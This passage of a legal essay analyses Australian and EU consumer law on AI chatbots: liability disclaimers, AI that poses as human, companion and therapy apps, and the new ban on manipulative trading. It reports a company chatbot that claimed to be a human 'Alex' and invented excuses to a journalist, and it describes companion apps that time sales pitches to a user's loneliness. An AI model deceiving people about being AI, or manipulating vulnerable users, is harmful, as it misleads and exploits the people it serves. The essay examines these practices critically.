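The advertisement invites her to act on the answers, although the terms advise against it. Under the reasoning in *TPG*, a court would probably give more weight to the advertisement because it persuaded her to subscribe. The exclusion of liability would be void against her section 60 claim, but she would still have to show a lack of care. The warning to check the answers would be little help, since she subscribed because she did not know her rights.

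The provider has a stronger argument under section 61, which guarantees that a service will be reasonably fit for a purpose the customer has made known. That guarantee does not apply if the customer did not rely on the supplier's skill or judgement, or if relying on it was unreasonable. The warning would be evidence on both questions. But a provider that advertises answers about legal rights would struggle to persuade a court that its customers acted unreasonably by relying on them.

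In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to stop making deceptive claims that its AI service could replace a human lawyer, as the law firm Revision Legal notes. *Through the AI-Looking Glass and What Consumers Find There* (2025) therefore overstates companies' freedom when it describes an "unregulated no-man's land" in which any company with suitable disclaimers can offer the public a legal chatbot and promise whatever sells. However, DoNotPay consented to the order, so it did not test how a court would treat a disclaimer.

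The provider could also argue that its terms merely describe what it sells. A business is free to offer a limited service, such as a chatbot that finds the right page on a regulator's website, and section 64 does not turn that into a promise of full legal advice. The subtitle of Paterson's seminar paper refers to "Contractual Devices for Limiting the Scope of Responsibility", which suggests she had this argument in mind. The argument depends on how the chatbot behaves, because if it tells users which remedy they must accept, the provider is supplying the advice that its terms exclude.

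If disclaimers have little effect, some providers might withdraw cheap legal help from people who would otherwise get none. Tan and colleagues take this risk seriously, and ask whether the help is valuable enough despite its errors rather than whether it matches a lawyer's. They also suggest that older systems with fixed rules may be as useful for some of these tasks, and more reliable. A provider worried about liability could use fixed questions to work out whether a customer is entitled to a refund, and use generative AI only to draft her letter to the shop.

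## Chatbots that seem human, and what consumers should be told

A chatbot can answer every refund question correctly and still mislead customers into thinking it is human. In her 2025 essay on AI that imitates people, Paterson considers what businesses should disclose about such systems and whether disclosure is enough. Her examples are AI influencers, companions and therapists, and software that tries to detect emotions.

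### From identity to capacity

Paterson thinks it relatively uncontroversial that AI should not deceive people about its identity. A ban on deception only prohibits conduct, but in practice it often requires disclosure. If customers cannot tell that they are dealing with AI, a business can usually comply only by telling them.

A system can be open about being AI and still give the impression that it understands the user or cares about them. Paterson argues that AI should not mislead people about its capacity either, and that the law might require a business to disclose the limits on what its system can understand or feel. A label such as "this chat uses AI" would not disclose those limits, because a grieving customer could read it and still believe that the system's condolences express real feeling.

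Even full disclosure may not stop people from treating a chatbot as human. Paterson cites ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA mostly turned users' own sentences back into questions, yet people credited it with human feelings even after being told that it was only a program. She infers that people may never quite abandon the idea that such a system is real, and may trust their emotional intuitions over a warning. ELIZA's users had little experience of computers, so familiarity might have weakened the effect since then, but today's chatbots are also far more convincing.

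Finally, Paterson considers whether using AI in deeply human dealings erodes human dignity, even if nobody is misled. An AI that expresses sympathy is only imitating it. She thinks this concern is strongest where people do not understand the system's limits or have little choice about using it. Some uses might therefore be wrong even if clearly labelled, although she does not propose banning any of her three main examples.

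### Influencers, companions and therapists

Lil Miquela, a computer-generated character, has more than three million followers on Instagram. If such a character recommends a face cream, it cannot have tried it. Paterson argues that a business using an AI influencer should disclose this because followers need to know it to judge the recommendation, much as they need to know when a human influencer is sponsored. The product may be worse than it looks when a real person uses it, or a follower may want it only because a particular "person" likes it. She would extend the duty to characters that promote a lifestyle and sell nothing. That is harder to base on consumer law, because there is no purchase that the false impression could have affected.

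The Replika app lets users design an avatar and, for a fee, chat with it as a companion. Its promotional material has described a companion "who cares". Few people take a supermarket literally when it advertises that it cares about its customers, but caring is close to being what a companion app sells. Paterson considers it deceptive to lead users to believe that the relationship is more than commercial.

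Users may learn little from an AI label, as Replika's updates show. The company changed the app in response to concerns about sexual and emotional violence, and Paterson does not question that aim. But frequent updates also erased some companions' personalities without explanation, which distressed their users. These users knew they had designed an avatar, but some seem not to have understood that the supplier could change it at will. A notice about that would have been more useful to them than a reminder that it was AI.

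Labelling a therapy chatbot as AI can itself cause problems. Paterson worries that people who know they are using AI may trust it too much because they credit it with superhuman insight. The therapy app Wysa, for example, promotes its chatbot as able to "listen and respond intelligently" to users' thoughts and emotions. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, gives another reason for misplaced trust. A person's confidence is usually some evidence that they are right, but a chatbot may sound just as confident when it is wrong.

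A therapy provider would therefore need to explain what its chatbot cannot do. It might state that no clinician reads the conversations and that the chatbot may fail to recognise a crisis. Paterson accepts that these apps respond to a shortage of care, but notes that their clinical benefit has not yet been established and that they attract people who may be in crisis.

### Danaher's objection

The philosopher John Danaher offers a reason to worry less about simulated feelings. His *Robot Betrayal* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception, which Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* briefly defines. External state deception misrepresents the outside world, as a lie does. Superficial state deception uses cues to suggest a capacity or feeling the robot lacks. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or feeling the robot has, such as the ability to record.

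According to Paterson, Danaher sees no significant deception in a robot that appears to have feelings, because people have no direct access to one another's feelings either. When a friend offers sympathy, we respond to the friend's words and expression, and we do the same with a robot.

Paterson replies that this assumes people know they are dealing with AI and that it feels nothing. A friend may fake sympathy, but both friends know from experience what sympathy feels like. Most people have no such experience to help them understand how an AI system produces its display of emotion, so they may wrongly infer that it feels as they do. She adds that this could change as people understand AI better, and the law on deception would then apply differently.

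Her reply is persuasive for users who misunderstand the system. It is weaker for someone who knows that a companion chatbot feels nothing and enjoys the conversation anyway, as a reader enjoys a novel. Danaher has the better argument in that case, at least about deception. But if outward behaviour is what matters, a company should not present a chatbot's affection as lasting when an update could end it overnight. An app that secretly steered conversations towards paid features would be worse, because that looks more like hidden state deception, which Danaher considers the most serious kind and describes as betrayal.

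### Harm without financial loss

Suppose a customer is closing a dead parent's phone account and receives a kind message from "Sarah in our bereavement team". The message comforts the customer, who later learns that Sarah was a chatbot. The company closed the account correctly and the customer lost no money, but on Paterson's view the company still wronged the customer, because misleading people treats them as a mere means to someone else's ends.

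Others would judge the deception by its results. In Technology and Society, the roboticist Ronald Arkin contrasts Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong with cases where deception might help, such as calming a panicking person during a rescue or caring for someone with dementia. Sarah's message is a poor example of such a case, because the company could have offered the same help without pretending a person had written it. Deception is much easier to defend when the truth would endanger someone than when it would only make customer service seem less warm.

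There is some evidence that people object to this sort of deception even when money is not involved. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* reports interviews about giving a care robot called Pepper the voice of a loved one. "That would deceive me, I don't want that," one older participant replied. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* cites criticism of Koko, a peer counselling app, for using ChatGPT in place of peers. A user could have found those messages helpful and still felt deceived. The interviews concerned a possible design and cannot show how common the objection is, but they suggest that some people outside philosophy share Paterson's concern.

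Australian law partly supports her view. A business can breach section 18 of the ACL without causing loss, but Sarah's customer would have to prove loss to recover damages.

### The charge of paternalism

If a label is not enough, the alternative might be to restrict some uses of AI, even for adults who want them. Paterson accepts that people commonly see bans based on moral harm alone as too paternalistic, but thinks this objection is weaker when users lack understanding or choice.

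The possible benefits make this charge more serious. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, notes that companions might reduce loneliness and let people have sensitive conversations without judgement, although she warns that they can be addictive or emotionally abusive. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), even simple voice agents can assist autistic adolescents and people with limited mobility. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* cites evidence that devices that respond emotionally may help older people more than those that do not. A rule against simulated emotion could therefore make these devices less helpful. The same paper cites calls for more research into what older adults think about such deception, and it would be sensible to do that research before restricting it on their behalf.

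The case for restricting a chatbot probably depends more on whether people can choose to use it than on the type of product. An adult who subscribes to a companion app, understands what it is and can leave easily has a strong claim to use it without interference. A resident whose care home replaces staff visits with a chatbot has no such choice, and labelling the chatbot would not give them one. Restrictions are easier to justify in the care home, even if both people use the same software.

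### Scripted and generated imitation

The supermarket chain Woolworths had a chatbot, Olive, that talked to customers about its "mother". Woolworths staff had written these lines, although they sound like a hallucination. A customer who knew that Olive was a chatbot would probably have taken them as an odd joke, but one who was unsure would have had good reason to think Olive was human.

*AI hallucinations and the dilemma of false or misleading information* (Miller, 2026) describes a reporter's exchange with what seemed to be a chatbot posing as a human. In late November 2025, Adelaide Miller was working on a story for Australia's ABC about cryptocurrency games and children, and she emailed questions to a game company called Aavegotchi. A detailed reply arrived in under ten seconds, signed by Alex Rivera, "community liaison". When she asked whether a bot had written it, an equally fast reply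 said that a human member of the team had, and was signed "Alex (real human)". She rang the number provided, but nobody picked up, and the next message said Alex had just stepped out for coffee. An email to the supposed manager bounced.

Miller concluded from the speed and the excuses that she was dealing with a chatbot. Nobody at the company confirmed this, but the exchange is hard to explain otherwise. The chatbot may have composed the line about coffee itself, because a generative system can produce an excuse to fit the conversation. But someone may have chosen Alex's name and job title, or instructed the system to pass as a member of staff. A company's instructions to its chatbot could therefore be important evidence.

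Section 18 applies equally to scripted and generated falsehoods. The difference matters more for a claim of deceit, which requires someone to have known that the statement was false or not to have cared whether it was. It also affects how a company can fix the problem. Woolworths could find Olive's lines and delete them, whereas a company with a generative chatbot would have to instruct it to identify itself as AI and then test whether it does so when customers ask in different ways.

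Miller was suspicious from the start, so she may not have been misled for long. But she had quoted Alex in her article as a spokesperson, and her readers had no reason to doubt that a person had spoken for the company. A court would have to decide whether answering a journalist was conduct in trade or commerce. Answering seems likely to qualify when the questions are about the company's product.

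A penalty would be harder to obtain, because a chatbot's claim to be human does not clearly fit the list in section 29 unless human contact is part of what the business sells. A counselling service that advertised real counsellors and supplied a chatbot would probably breach that section. For an ordinary helpdesk, the ACCC might have to rely on section 18, which carries no fine.

### Duties to disclose in Australia and the EU

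The ACL contains no express rule that a chatbot must identify itself. A duty to disclose arises under section 18 when silence would mislead, which depends on the overall impression the chatbot gives. A shop may not need to say much about a menu with a robot icon, but it would need to say more about a chatbot that has a human name and photograph and pauses as if typing. This position matches Paterson's argument that a ban on deception often requires disclosure, which fits her earlier case for using transparency to support consumer law.

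Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act expressly requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms. A provider is usually the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A shop that commissions its own chatbot can be a provider, but if it uses an unmodified off-the-shelf chatbot, the duty falls on the supplier. In Australia, the shop would answer to the customer in both cases.

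Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the exception for obvious AI applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt left". Chatbots on customer helpdesks do not qualify. It is not enough to mention AI in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant" or announce that services on a website use AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but reminders will probably be needed for companion chatbots and in areas such as health advice, legal help and complaints handling.

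Providers must also design their systems to disclose that they are AI whenever a person asks or seems confused. This requirement is meant to prevent denials like Alex's. The guidelines suggest a label at the top of any email an AI agent sends. Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose whom it is acting for.

Article 50(1) does much less to inform people about what a chatbot is capable of. It is partly meant to help people decide how far to trust a system, but the notice it requires tells them only that the system is AI, not whether it can care about anyone. A companion app could give every notice on time and still advertise a friend who loves its users. The European Commission leaves such claims largely to general consumer law, which bans misleading statements about a product's main characteristics. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) describes the guidelines as aiming for "calibrated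 trust" in companion and high-stakes settings, but reminders that a system is AI will do little for therapy users who trust it because it is AI.

Australia could adopt an express duty without waiting for a court to decide how much section 18 implies. Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney told Miller that there is limited time to build disclosure into AI systems, because adding it later could be very costly. The arguments against a duty are that section 18 already covers the worst conduct and that people stop noticing notices, a problem the European Commission calls "banner blindness". The second argument hardly applies to the duty to answer honestly when someone asks, which adds no banner, costs little and helps people when they want to know.

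### Influence that misleads nobody

Suppose a widower pays A$20 a month for a companion app and talks to it every day. After a year, it starts suggesting an A$3,000 lifetime plan, always on evenings when he has written that he is lonely. The app discloses on every screen that the companion is AI, and the price and terms are accurate. If he buys the plan, which he cannot afford, he could struggle to show that anything had misled him.

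In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pat Pataranutaporn and Robert Mahari argue that worries about AI focus too much on "subversion rather than seduction". They are concerned with harm from a relationship the user finds hard to resist. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that a companion's ability to adapt to a user's personality and tastes may also increase its influence over what the user does.

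Paterson and Bant (2026) turn to undue influence, a doctrine that lets a court undo a transaction when one party's influence left the other without a free and independent choice. In *Johnson v Buttress* (1936), the High Court of Australia set aside an elderly man's transfer of his home to a relative of his late wife, on whom he had come to depend. In such a relationship of trust, the weaker party does not have to prove that anyone lied. The court presumes undue influence, and the stronger party has to show that the choice was free.

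The doctrine's focus on human influence is an obstacle because, as Paterson and Bant note in their abstract, AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. But the human role in defining those purposes may help the widower, since the company designed the companion and received his money. A court could treat the companion's influence as the company's own, just as it would treat a chatbot's answer as the shop's. It would be harder to find a relationship of trust between the widower and a company whose staff may never have heard of him.

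The law could also treat the company as a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that AI systems marketed as advisers, therapists or companions encourage the delegation, trust and vulnerability that fiduciary law depends on. A fiduciary duty could stop the company from designing the sales pitch, while undue influence would only let the widower undo one purchase. But it would be a heavy obligation to impose on every business that sells a friendly chatbot.

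Parliament has addressed part of the problem by banning unfair trading practices. The bill became law after both Houses passed it without amendment on 2 July 2026, according to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026). The ban takes effect on 1 July 2027. Paterson and Bant asked in a 2020 article whether Australia should adopt such a ban.

The new section 28B of the ACL applies when a business manipulates a consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision, and the conduct causes detriment or is likely to. Thompson, Hick and colleagues (2026) explain in *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime* that the business need not have intended to manipulate anyone. They put the maximum penalty for a company at A$100 million, three times the benefit or 30 per cent of turnover, whichever is greatest.

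The widower's case seems to fit. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) quotes the government's explanation of manipulation as wrongful interference that changes a consumer's behaviour against their interests, which may involve exploiting common biases. A sales pitch timed for an evening when the consumer is lonely is a plausible example. Detriment can include wasted time, frustration or reduced choice as well as lost money, so the section might also cover a companion chatbot that pleads with users not to cancel.

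Business groups objected that this makes the ban too uncertain. The Australian Industry Group warned that courts might later condemn common marketing techniques, and wanted the law to cover only material financial detriment. That change would have excluded much of the harm that companion chatbots may cause. Consumer groups complained that the draft focused on the sale and neglected problems that arise afterwards, when a user's attachment to a companion grows.

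Courts will still have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The government did not intend the ban to cover legitimate or generally accepted sales practices, but companion apps are too new to have many settled practices. If the widower's companion had mentioned the lifetime plan only once, at an ordinary time, that would be much harder to call manipulation.
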